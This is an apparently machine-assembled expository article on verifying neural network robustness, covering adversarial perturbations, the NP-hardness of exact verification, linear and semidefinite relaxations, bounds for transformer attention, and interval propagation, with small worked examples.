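# Approximation, layer-by-layer propagation and clustering in the verification of neural network robustness

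## What it means to verify that a network is robust

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and gives it one label from a fixed list. Developers train the network on labelled examples, then measure the share of new examples it labels correctly. A high share is only weak evidence that the network will correctly label inputs nobody has tried. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, trace this concern to Szegedy and colleagues, who found in 2013 that slightly altered inputs could make a well-trained network give a wrong label, and to Goodfellow and colleagues, who later described a systematic way to produce such inputs. Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples and the alterations adversarial perturbations. Some perturbations are too small for a person to notice.

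Verifying robustness means proving that no perturbation within a stated limit changes the label the network assigns to an input. Robustness is an attractive property to verify partly because it can be stated mathematically. Bollig (2026) points out in *Verification of Neural Networks* that nobody can define exactly when a picture shows a dog, and that the network would hardly be needed if someone could. It is much easier to specify that small changes to a particular picture must not change its label from "dog".

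### The network, the region and the margin

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Each layer receives a vector z from the layer before it, computes Wz + b, and applies an activation function to each entry of the result. Training sets the weight matrix W and bias vector b, which then stay fixed. In a ReLU network, the activation function is ReLU(t) = max(0, t). The last layer usually has no activation function and produces one score per label. The label with the highest score is the network's prediction. Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, fit the same definition if missing connections are treated as weights of zero.

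Every step except the ReLUs is linear, so the network is piecewise linear. The input space divides into pieces, and inside each piece every score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

The perturbation region is the set of inputs over which the label must not change. It usually contains every input within distance ε of a given input x0, and its shape depends on how distance is measured. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of the changes to all the entries, the ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single entry. A move from (0, 0) to (1, 1) has length 2 under ℓ1, about 1.41 under ℓ2 and 1 under ℓ∞. For an image, an ℓ∞ limit allows every pixel to change by up to ε at once, while an ℓ1 limit caps the total change, which may be concentrated in a few pixels. Verifiers often use the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms because their regions have flat sides, so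 linear inequalities describe them exactly (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*). An ℓ2 region is round and needs a quadratic constraint.

For each rival class, the margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of the rival. The network is robust on the region if the margin stays positive at every point of it, for every rival:

minimum over the region of (correct score − rival score) > 0.

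Verification thus becomes a search for a minimum. A classifier with ten labels has nine rivals, hence nine minima to check.

The definition has to be local, applying to one region at a time. Wurm (2024) observes in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* that a classifier with more than one label can hardly ever be robust around every input, because two areas with different labels must meet somewhere and inputs near the border lie within ε of both. Choosing ε takes judgement. Meng and colleagues note that a negligible ε makes the result uninformative, while a large one can include inputs so different from the original that another label would be reasonable.

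### An example small enough to solve by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1. It has two hidden neurons,

a1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and a2 = ReLU(x1 − x2),

and two output scores. The correct class always scores 2.5. The rival scores a1 + a2. The region is a square, which is also the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around the point (0, 0).

Over this square both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 range from −2 to 2, so each hidden neuron outputs zero at some inputs and a positive number at others. A ReLU neuron whose input can take either sign within the region is an unstable neuron. With two of them there are four cases, and in each the rival score is linear:

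| x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | Rival score | Largest value in the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 2·x1 | 2 |
| positive | zero or negative | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| zero or negative | positive | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| zero or negative | zero or negative | 0 | 0 |

The rival score is at most 2, which it reaches everywhere on the edge x1 = 1. The smallest margin is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, so the network is robust.

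The same reasoning shows how large the region can be before the label can change. On a square from −ε to ε in both directions, the rival score has a maximum of 2ε, so the margin stays positive for every ε below 1.25. Some verifiers report this critical distance instead of a yes-or-no answer.

### Why testing cannot settle the question

A single bad input is enough to show that a network is not robust, but proving robustness by testing inputs one by one would require checking all of them, and there are too many. Even a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 10^374 variants if each pixel can only keep its value or move one step up or down.

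Random sampling can easily miss adversarial inputs, as the example network shows. If the correct class scored 1.99 instead of 2.5, the network would no longer be robust, because the rival's score reaches 2. But the adversarial inputs would fill only a thin strip along one edge, about one four-hundredth of the square, and a hundred inputs drawn at random would miss it nearly four times in five. An attack algorithm that moves step by step towards higher rival scores would find the strip quickly here. In a large network, the same algorithm can get stuck far from the worst input, so a failed attack may mean that no adversarial example exists or only that the search was poor. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) reports that testing works on much larger networks than verification does but gives no provable guarantees.

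A verifier can report that the network is robust, that it is not robust, or that the result is inconclusive. If it reports that the network is not robust, it should ideally supply a counterexample, an input in the region for which the network gives a label other than the required one. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once.

A verifier is sound if it reports "robust" only when the property holds. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answered "could not tell" to every query would be sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it decides every query correctly. Meng and colleagues describe a sound verifier as having no missed violations and a complete one as raising no false alarms.

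When an incomplete verifier returns "not proved", the network may still be robust. Suppose a method could establish only that the rival score in the example network stays at or below 3. This bound is true, but it guarantees a margin of only −0.5, so the method would have to answer "not proved" for a network that is in fact robust. Some tools print "violated" instead. Liu and colleagues warn that this label can be wrong, because the tool has computed a set of possible outputs that is larger than the real one, and the outputs that break the rule may all lie in the excess. Without a counterexample, a failed proof may reflect the verifier's imprecision rather than a lack of robustness in the network.

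### Why exact verification is hard

Checking every case, as in the table of four, is already a complete verification method. For each combination of "zero" and "positive" across the unstable neurons, the network is linear, so finding the smallest margin is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. But each unstable neuron doubles the number of possible combinations, so n of them give up to 2^n cases. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked with prototype networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons, for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. If all 300 were unstable, there would be up to 2^300 cases, a number with 91 digits.

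The number of unstable neurons depends on the region as well as the network. If the example's square shrinks to the points within 0.2 of (0.5, 0), both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 stay between 0.1 and 0.9, so neither neuron is unstable. The rival score is then 2·x1, and one linear calculation gives a smallest margin of 1.1.

A cleverer method probably cannot avoid the case count in general. Katz and colleagues argued that the decision problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. The problem is to decide whether some input that satisfies given linear constraints leads to outputs that satisfy others, which covers the search for a counterexample. A problem is in NP if every "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check in reasonable time (polynomial in the size of the problem), and NP-complete if every other problem in NP also translates into it. Nobody has found a fast general algorithm for any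 NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Their argument translates a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false variables, or their negations, by "or". The question is whether some assignment of truth values makes every clause true. Write true as 1 and false as 0, and give the network one input per variable. The expression 1 − x computes "not x". For a clause with entries q1, q2 and q3,

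y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

equals 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The ReLU prevents a clause with several true entries from counting more than once. Adding up the y values then gives the number of satisfied clauses, and with m clauses the sum can reach m exactly when the formula has a solution.

One gap remains, because a network accepts 0.5 as readily as 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues added a small sub-network, or gadget, for each input, intended to force its value close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, showed that it does not work: every value between 0 and 1 meets the condition. Their replacement computes

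ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2,

which is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and nowhere else. They also repaired the other half of the proof. Katz and colleagues had taken the offending input itself as the checkable evidence, without showing that one could always write it down briefly. Sälzer and Lange use the on-or-off state of each ReLU instead, which turns the check into a linear program. The original conclusion stands.

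A further construction by Sälzer and Lange matches the definition of robustness almost directly. It has a single hidden layer, and its inputs range over all values from 0 to 1, which is an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/2. For a formula with n variables, the output is

the sum over variables of [ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2)], minus the sum over clauses of ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3).

Each variable adds at most 1/2 to the output, and reaches 1/2 only when its value is exactly 0 or 1. When every variable is 0 or 1, each unsatisfied clause subtracts 1. The output therefore reaches n/2 if the formula has a solution and stays below n/2 if it has none. Suppose this output is the rival score and the correct class always scores n/2, just as the correct class in the example network always scores 2.5. The margin is then positive over the whole region exactly when the formula has no solution, so a fast and complete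 robustness verifier would also be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

In this translation, "robust" corresponds to "no solution". Wurm accordingly proves that deciding robustness for ReLU networks and ℓ∞ regions is co-NP-complete, which means that deciding non-robustness is NP-complete. In practice, there is short evidence whenever a network is not robust, but nobody knows a form of proof of robustness that stays short for every network.

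Simplifying the network does little to make verification easier. Sälzer and Lange show that the search for a counterexample stays NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) even when the weights and biases take only three values: one negative, zero and one positive. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) reaches a matching result for two-layer networks, starting instead from a problem about cutting graphs in two. For narrow networks, *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) encodes an entire truth assignment in the base-4 digits of one input number, and proves NP-completeness for a version of the problem that allows only the digits 1 and 3. Limiting the number of ReLUs does help, and Sälzer and Lange find that the problem can be solved in polynomial time when that number is bounded.

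These results concern the worst case, and the networks in the proofs are built to encode logic problems. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) uses the same idea to turn logical formulas into 96 test problems for verifiers. A trained network may have few unstable neurons over a small region around a typical input. The theory rules out a method that is fast, sound and complete on every network, unless all NP-complete problems can be solved quickly, but it does not rule out methods that work well on the networks people build.

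### Three strategies

Verifiers use approximation to handle non-linearity. The bend in each unstable ReLU splits the problem into two cases, so n unstable ReLUs can produce up to 2^n cases. To solve one easy problem instead, the verifier replaces each unstable ReLU with a relaxation, a simpler set of constraints that allows everything the true neuron can do and more. If the margin stays positive under these looser constraints, it is also positive in the real network. A negative result means only that robustness was not proved.

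Determining whether a neuron in the tenth layer is unstable requires limits on the values in the ninth layer, which depend on those in the eighth, and so on back to the input. Layer-by-layer propagation therefore starts from the perturbation region and moves forward through the network, describing every value that could occur at each layer. Meng and colleagues note that when these descriptions are approximate, the imprecision builds up from layer to layer, and a deep network may fail the check even though it is robust.

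Clustering is a way to choose which regions to verify. The definition of robustness takes x0 and ε as given, and in practice the person running the verifier picks them, often using a ball of conventional size around a test image. Clustering instead groups labelled data to find regions where the examples share a label. A separate verifier must then check each region, because the grouping doesn't prove that the network assigns the same label throughout it.

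## Approximation: replacing non-linear functions by bounds

Approximation replaces non-linear functions with looser constraints that permit everything the real network does, so any property proved for the constraints also holds for the network. This is true for any depth, non-linear function or training method. The verifier can also choose a kind of constraint for which fast algorithms exist.

### Enclosing a sigmoid in boxes

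Pulina and Tacchella were among the first to apply this idea, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010). Their networks used the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. They replaced the curve with boxes because no algorithm can settle every question about formulas that contain such functions.

One way to bound the sigmoid is to cut the horizontal axis into pieces of width p. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so the curve rises by at most p/4 within a piece. On a piece that starts at t, a box from σ(t) to σ(t) + p/4 therefore contains that part of the curve. With boxes in place of sigmoids, the network becomes a set of linear constraints joined by "and" and "or", which an existing solver, HySAT, can check.

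Their test case predicted the position of a robot arm's tip along one axis from the angles of its six joints. The network had six inputs, three hidden neurons and one output. The property to prove was that the output stays within fixed limits for every permitted input, which concerns a range of values instead of a label, but the inclusion argument is the same. Their tool worked in a loop:

1. The solver looks for a small block of inputs on which the boxed network could break the limits. If there is none, the real network is safe and the loop ends.
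2. Otherwise the tool runs the real network on the midpoint of that block. If the real output breaks the limits, the tool has a true counterexample and the loop ends.
3. If the real output stays within the limits, the alarm was false. The tool divides p by 1.1, which makes every box smaller, and starts again.

Meng and colleagues describe the general scheme, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, as a standard technique from the verification of ordinary software and hardware. Pulina and Tacchella called their version "triggered" instead of "guided" because a false alarm makes the tool refine everywhere, without identifying where the boxes were too coarse. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a guided version for S-shaped functions, which refines only the region around the counterexample so that the number of cases does not explode.

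The robot data covered positions from −0.35 to 0.35 metres. Starting from p = 0.5, the tool took one round and under a second to prove that the network's output stays within ±0.6 metres. Proving ±0.575 took eleven rounds and about six seconds, and at ±0.55 the tool found a true counterexample. Limits close to the network's real range needed finer boxes, which took much longer to check. For the easy limit of ±0.65, HySAT needed 0.13 seconds at p = 0.5, 30 seconds at p = 0.05 and about 27 hours at p = 0.005.

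Pulina and Tacchella also added the false alarms to the training data and retrained the network, after which they could prove a range of ±0.45. However, Ehlers (2017) writes in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* that their networks had six nodes, far too few for most practical applications.

A box is imprecise partly because it allows any output in its range to be paired with any input in its range. Its constraints therefore don't capture the fact that a larger input produces a larger output, whereas bounds made of sloping lines do.

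### The triangle around a ReLU

Suppose the verifier knows that the input z of a ReLU neuron lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. The output a = max(0, z) is never below 0 and never below z, which gives two constraints. For the upper side, note that the graph of the ReLU is flat and then bends upwards. A straight line between its two end points, (l, 0) and (u, u), therefore runs on or above it. That line has slope u/(u − l), so the three constraints are

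a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Together they enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). All three corners lie on the graph, so any convex set containing the graph must contain the triangle. Given only l and u, no convex relaxation of this one neuron is tighter.

The triangle allows outputs above the true one but never below it. Left of zero, the true output is 0 and the gap under the upper line grows as z increases. Right of zero, the gap is −l(u − z)/(u − l), which shrinks as z increases. The gap is therefore greatest at z = 0, where it equals

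−ul/(u − l).

The greatest error is 1 for l = −2 and u = 2, but only about 0.095 for l = −0.1 and u = 2, because the input barely reaches below zero. For a given interval width, the greatest error is largest when the interval is centred on zero, where it equals a quarter of the width. When l and u have the same sign, the neuron is stable and the verifier can use the exact linear function.

### Chords and tangents for curved functions

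Two lines can also enclose a sigmoid, although it has no corner. The curve bends upwards for negative z and downwards for positive z. Where it bends downwards, a chord joining two of its points lies below the curve between them, and a tangent lies above it. Where it bends upwards, the chord lies above the curve and the tangent below. If the whole interval from l to u lies on one side of zero, one chord and one tangent are enough to bound the sigmoid.

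On the interval from 0 to 2, the chord from σ(0) = 0.5 to σ(2) ≈ 0.881 bounds the curve from below, and the tangent at z = 1 bounds it from above. The vertical distance between the two lines ranges from about 0.034 to 0.047. With p = 0.5, Pulina and Tacchella's method would cover the same interval with four boxes, each 0.125 high.

When an interval spans zero, the chord can cross the curve, so the verifier may need a different line. For the upper bound, it draws a line from the left end point (l, σ(l)) that touches the curve to the right of zero. If the touching point would lie beyond u, the chord already runs above the curve and the verifier uses the chord instead. The lower bound mirrors this construction, with a line from the right end point that touches the curve to the left of zero. The same rules cover tanh because it is a stretched and shifted sigmoid, tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1.

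*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN, a single framework of this kind for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and arctan that can also use quadratic bounds. Every tangent point gives a valid bound, but some give tighter ones, and Zhang, Wu and colleagues studied how to choose the point in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (2022). A verifier can also replace the curve with several straight, sloping pieces. According to *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (2026), most later methods that do this fix the pieces once, to meet a chosen error for each function, and do not refine them after a false alarm as Pulina and Tacchella did.

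### The whole network as a linear program

Once every non-linear function has linear bounds, the network can be described by linear equations and inequalities. The variables are the entries of the input and the values z and a of every neuron. The affine maps Wz + b link each layer to the next, linear inequalities define the perturbation region, and triangle bounds constrain each unstable ReLU. Minimising the margin under these constraints is a linear program, and verification requires one such program for each rival class.

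The triangles need l and u before the program exists. Ehlers obtains first values by interval arithmetic, which adds up the smallest and the largest possible contribution of each term in a neuron's input. He then uses the program to improve its own ingredients: he minimises and maximises each neuron's value under the current constraints, builds thinner triangles from the new limits, and repeats until the limits hardly change. Max-pooling, an operation that keeps the largest of several values, also fits. If its inputs c1, …, ck have lower limits l1, …, lk, its output d satisfies

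d ≥ ci for every i, and d ≤ (c1 + … + ck) − (l1 + … + lk) + the largest li.

The upper bound holds because all the inputs except the largest contribute at least their lower limits to the sum.

In the example network, both hidden neurons have inputs between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic limits each output to 2, so the rival score a1 + a2 is at most 4. A linear program with the triangle constraints a1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 and a2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 lowers this bound to 3. The true maximum is 2 and the correct class always scores 2.5, so the network is robust, but neither bound is tight enough to prove it. If the correct class always scored 3.5, only the linear program would prove robustness.

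Ehlers's repetition can close a gap like this one because he also adds the condition for a counterexample to the program, so the limits have to cover only the inputs that might break the property. In the example, a counterexample needs a rival score of at least 2.5. The triangles cap that score at x1 + 2, so x1 must be at least 0.5, and the inputs of both neurons can then fall no lower than −0.5. The new upper lines are a ≤ 0.8z + 0.4. Adding them for the two neurons gives a rival score of at most 1.6·x1 + 0.8, which is at most 2.4. This is below 2.5, so the second round proves robustness. For many networks, however, the limits stop improving before they settle the question, so Ehlers built the relaxation into an exact search that splits the remaining cases.

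His experiments show how much the relaxation helps such a search. On 500 queries about a network that predicts vehicle collisions, the general-purpose solvers Gurobi and Yices took too long for practical use. When Ehlers gave them the linear constraints as well, Gurobi became slightly faster than his own tool on most queries. For a network of 1,341 nodes that classifies handwritten digits, his tool proved in under two minutes that changing the inner pixels of one "3" by up to 8% of the intensity range cannot make the network classify it as a "4". With changes of up to 12%, the tool had no answer after four hours. A wider region makes more neurons unstable and their triangles taller, so the relaxation rules out fewer cases.

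### A valid bound without solving the program

Solving a linear program with a variable for every neuron, for every image and every rival class, is too slow for large networks. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) avoids this by working with the program's dual, which is the problem of combining its constraints to prove a bound.

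The bound of 3 in the example has a proof of this sort. Add the two upper lines:

a1 + a2 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

This proof adds three constraints, the two upper lines and x1 ≤ 1, each with weight 1. Other weights also give a proof. For example, we could bound the two x2 terms separately instead of cancelling them, by also adding x2 ≤ 1 and −x2 ≤ 1 with weight 1/2 each. The total would then be 4, the same as with separate limits. This bound is looser but still true, because adding true inequalities with non-negative weights always gives a true inequality.

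A feasible dual solution is a set of weights for which the variables match up in this way. Any such solution gives a valid bound, and the dual problem is to find the weights that give the tightest one. A verifier can therefore stop early or guess good weights without risking a false proof. An approximate solution to the original program does not guarantee a valid bound, because it describes only one possible behaviour of the relaxed network and there may be a worse one.

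Wong and Kolter found that the dual has the same layered structure as the network, so one backward pass can compute a feasible solution to it.

1. At the output, the rival score has coefficient 1 on each of a1 and a2.
2. At each unstable ReLU, the upper line replaces a by u/(u − l) times z plus the constant −ul/(u − l). Here the factor is 1/2 and the constant is 1, so the coefficients on the two neuron inputs become 1/2 and the constants add up to 2.
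3. At the first weight matrix, (x1 + x2)/2 + (x1 − x2)/2 leaves coefficient 1 on x1 and 0 on x2.
4. Over an ℓ∞ region of radius ε around the origin, these terms add at most ε times the sum of the coefficients' sizes, which is 1. The bound is 2 + 1 = 3.

A neuron whose coefficient is negative needs a lower line. Since a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, a ≥ αz holds for every slope α between 0 and 1, and each α gives a different valid bound. Wong and Kolter fix α = u/(u − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one and turns the whole pass into a linear calculation. The limits l and u for deeper layers come from running the same calculation on each earlier layer in turn, so the method is both a relaxation and a form of linear bound propagation.

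Wong and Kolter could compute the bound fast enough to use it during training, adjusting the weights to improve it. On MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, they trained a convolutional network with a proved error below 5.8%, and so a certified accuracy above 94%, under ℓ∞ changes of up to ε = 0.1, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. This network's weights had adapted to the relaxation, so the result is weak evidence of how the same bound would perform on a network trained in the ordinary way.

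### Where the looseness comes from

These methods are sound as long as every enclosure contains its function and the limits l and u are correct. They are incomplete because the relaxed network can produce outputs that the real one cannot. In the example, at the corner x1 = x2 = 1, the second neuron's input and true output are both 0, but its triangle allows an output of 1. The first neuron outputs its maximum of 2 at the same corner, so the program returns a total of 3.

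In a network with one hidden layer, this excess arises only at neurons whose larger outputs reduce the margin. Neurons whose smaller outputs reduce the margin add no error of their own, because the lower sides of the triangle follow the ReLU exactly. The excess grows in deeper networks, because wide limits at one layer produce tall triangles, which widen the limits at the next layer.

Shrinking the region lowers the bound and can make a proof possible, but it does not always reduce the bound's relative error. In the example, the square from −ε to ε is centred where both ReLUs bend. The triangle bound on the rival score is 3ε and the true maximum is 2ε, so the bound is 1.5 times the true maximum however small the square is.

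The triangles also treat each neuron separately once its input is known, even though neurons share inputs. No better triangle exists for the same bounds, so any improvement has to come from tighter bounds, constraints that link several neurons, or splitting the problem into cases.

### Semidefinite relaxations

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, link neurons through the products of their values. They start from an exact description of the ReLU:

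a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a(a − z) = 0.

The last condition forces a to equal either 0 or z, and the other two ensure that it equals the larger. Because the last condition contains products of variables, a linear program cannot include it directly. The method introduces a new variable for every product of two quantities, such as a1·a2 or x1·a1, and arranges these variables in a square matrix P, whose rows and columns correspond to the constant 1, the inputs and the neurons. All the conditions are linear in the entries of P.

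The entries of P must also be products. For true values, P = vv^T, where v lists the constant, the inputs and the neuron values. Matrices of this form do not form a convex set, so the method requires only that P be positive semidefinite, meaning that w^T P w ≥ 0 for every vector w. Every matrix vv^T satisfies this condition, because w^T vv^T w = (w·v)^2. Other matrices satisfy it too, so the result is a relaxation. The problem is now a semidefinite program, which standard algorithms can solve efficiently in theory.

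Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate the gain with the same pair of neurons as the example network, ReLU(x1 + x2) and ReLU(x1 − x2). The bound is easy to follow by hand. Write z1 and z2 for the two neuron inputs. The condition a(a − z) = 0 is the same as (a − z/2)² = z²/4, so a is at most z/2 + |z|/2. Adding the two neurons gives

a1 + a2 ≤ x1 + (|z1| + |z2|)/2.

The inputs constrain each other because z1² + z2² = 2·x1² + 2·x2², which is at most 4. Each input can reach 2, but they cannot both do so at the same point. Under this constraint |z1| + |z2| is at most 2√2, so the rival score is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The semidefinite program's maximum is exactly this value, which is below 2.5, so the relaxation proves the example network robust in one step.

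| Method | Bound on the rival score | Correct class scores 3.5 | Correct class scores 2.5 | Largest ε it can prove at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate limits | 4 | not proved | not proved | about 0.63 |
| Triangle linear program | 3 | proved | not proved | about 0.83 |
| Semidefinite program | 2.41 | proved | proved | about 1.04 |
| Exact | 2 | proved | proved | 1.25 |

For a single neuron, the semidefinite constraints are no tighter than the triangle, but they become tighter when many neurons share inputs. For networks with random weights, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the gap between the two relaxations grows with the square root of the dimension. On MNIST, they obtained useful guarantees at ε = 0.1 for a moderate-sized network trained on attacked images without regard to verification. Earlier relaxations had given useful guarantees on such networks only for smaller changes,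 such as ε = 0.05. An exact method by Tjeng and Tedrake reached ε = 0.1 on a similar network at about the same time.

The drawback is that P is large. For an image with 784 pixels and a layer of 500 neurons, P has 1,285 rows and about 826,000 distinct entries, while a linear program needs 1,284 variables for the same inputs and outputs. Doubling the number of pixels and neurons roughly quadruples the number of entries, and the solver must keep the whole matrix positive semidefinite while it searches.

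### Softmax and attention

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain a non-linear part that takes many inputs at once. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are vectors that stand for pieces of text or patches of an image. In an attention head, each token produces a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the head multiplies that token's query with the key of every token it attends to, which gives one score per key. The softmax function turns the scores s1, …, sK into positive weights that add up to 1,

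weight j = e^(sj) / (e^(s1) + … + e^(sK)),

and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values.

Linear relaxation handles these operations in sequence. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes self-attention as two matrix multiplications with a softmax between them, each of which needs its own linear bounds. The multiplications are non-linear here because a perturbation can change both factors. If q and k have lower limits q0 and k0, then (q − q0)(k − k0) ≥ 0, which rearranges into a linear lower bound on the product:

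qk ≥ q0·k + k0·q − q0·k0.

The upper limits give a second lower bound, and combining one variable's upper limit with the other's lower limit gives two upper bounds. At the midpoint of both ranges, each bound differs from the true product by a quarter of the product of the two widths. For example, if q and k both range from −1 to 1, their product at (0, 0) is 0, but the bounds allow any value from −1 to 1.

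*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) replaces the relaxation of the softmax with an exact calculation. Given an interval for each score, the verifier computes the smallest possible softmax-weighted sum of given coefficients c1, …, cK. The sum is monotonic in each score when the others are fixed, so some minimum has every score at an end point of its interval, which leaves 2^K combinations. The minimum also puts as much weight as possible on the small coefficients and as little as possible on the large ones. After sorting the coefficients in increasing order, the verifier therefore needs to test only K + 1 combinations, in which the first m scores take their upper limits and the rest take their lower limits, where m runs from 0 to K.

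Suppose there are three scores, each between 0 and ln 2, so that each exponential lies between 1 and 2, and the coefficients are 0, 1 and 5. The four candidates are 6/3 = 2, 6/4 = 1.5, 7/5 = 1.4 and 12/6 = 2. The exact minimum is 1.4, reached when the first two scores are ln 2 and the third is 0.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi combined this step with CROWN and tested it on small image classifiers with one attention block. On a model that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones using 16 tokens, at ε = 0.03, CROWN alone proved 20.3% of the correctly classified images robust, and the combination proved 77.8%. With all ten digits at ε = 0.02, the share rose only from 3.3% to 12.9%. They also tested a block with further non-linear layers after the attention on images of clothing at ε = 0.02. There, the share of all test images proved robust rose from 5.6% to 14.0%, compared with the 70.8% that the network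 classified correctly.

They also prove that no sound method can do better from the score intervals and coefficients alone. The remaining looseness must come from dependencies that the intervals leave out. The scores vary together because they depend on the same input, and an input that raises a token's score may also change its value. Separate intervals allow the worst score and the worst value to occur together even when no input produces both.

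Ataei (2026) argues in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* that the main difficulty is the product of query and key, and that the softmax has been wrongly blamed. With a fixed query, an algorithm can compute the exact worst case for one head in polynomial time over box-shaped and ellipsoidal regions. When the query also varies, the problem is NP-hard over boxes, even with only two tokens. In a language model such as GPT-2, the token that supplies the query also supplies one of the keys, so perturbing it changes both sides of the product. This is compatible with the large gains from Vertex-Softmax, because a poor softmax relaxation can make a bound too loose to be useful in practice even if the softmax is not what makes the exact problem hard.

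Ataei's own relaxation combines chords with the matrix of products from semidefinite programming. The exponential function bends upwards, so a convex program can represent its lower side exactly, and a chord bounds it from above. The matrix represents how the scores and values vary together. The guaranteed error of the resulting bound shrinks roughly with the square of the region's radius. The head's output moves roughly in proportion to the radius, so the relative error approaches zero as the region shrinks, whereas the triangle bound in the example network stays 50% too high at every size.

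The same analysis explains why relaxing one operation at a time gives looser bounds. A verifier that bounds the query–key product, the softmax and the weighted sum separately adds up the worst second-order error of each, even if no single input causes them all. Ataei tested this on all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. His bounds were tighter than those of CROWN on every head, typically by a factor of four to twenty, and also tighter than those of α-CROWN, which optimises the slopes α instead of fixing them. Each bound applies to the output of one head along one direction when the normalised tokens entering that head are perturbed. A robustness proof for the whole model would have to combine all the heads with the layers between them.

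## Propagation: carrying a set of inputs through the layers

To prove anything about a whole network, a verifier must connect the bounds on individual activation functions across layers. Ehlers did this by writing the whole network as one linear program. Layer-by-layer propagation instead starts with a set of inputs and describes the possible outputs of each layer in turn, ending with the set of possible scores. If the correct class has the highest score throughout this final set, the network is robust for those inputs.

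The main argument for this approach is that it takes little computation. Running a network on one image consists mostly of multiplying vectors by weight matrices, which graphics processors (GPUs) do very quickly. If the set has a compact description, pushing it through a layer is the same kind of work. The fastest version needs about twice the arithmetic of a single run but covers all of the infinitely many inputs in the region. Propagation doesn't search through cases, so it avoids checking the 2^n combinations of unstable neurons.

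### Why sound steps make a sound whole

These methods are based on abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing ordinary programs. The analyst runs a program on descriptions of sets of values instead of on particular values. Each operation needs a rule, called an abstract transformer, that takes a description of a set and returns a description of a set containing every possible result. For squaring, such a rule could turn "between −1 and 2" into "between 0 and 4". In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to neural networks and described their tool as the first sound and scalable analyser for deep neural networks.

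The whole analysis is sound by induction on the layers. The first set is the input region itself. Suppose the set computed for layer k − 1 contains every vector that layer can produce from the region. The rule for layer k returns a set containing the result for each member of the previous set, so this new set contains every vector layer k can produce. The argument applies to any number of layers, up to the scores. For a new type of layer, it is enough to prove that the layer's rule returns a set containing the result for each member of the set it is given.

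Precision is harder to preserve because each set usually contains some vectors that no input produces, and the next rule must propagate these along with the real ones.

Propagation therefore still requires approximation. To keep the description compact, the verifier has to bound every nonlinear function, using much the same lines as a linear program would. But it combines these bounds through matrix arithmetic, so no general solver has to handle the whole network at once.

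### Intervals

The simplest description gives each neuron a lower and an upper limit. Write c for the vector of midpoints and r for the vector of half-widths. An affine layer turns them into

c′ = Wc + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its size. A ReLU turns the limits l and u into max(0, l) and max(0, u). Each layer costs two matrix–vector products, against one in an ordinary run.

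In the example network, intervals again bound the rival score a1 + a2 between 0 and 4, which is too wide a range to prove robustness.

The value 4 requires both a1 = 2 and a2 = 2, but a1 reaches 2 only at x1 = x2 = 1, while a2 reaches 2 only at x1 = 1 and x2 = −1. Intervals record the range of each neuron but not which values occur together, so the next layer's bounds must cover every pairing. For the same reason, if x ranges from −1 to 1, interval arithmetic gives x − x a range from −2 to 2, although the answer is always 0.

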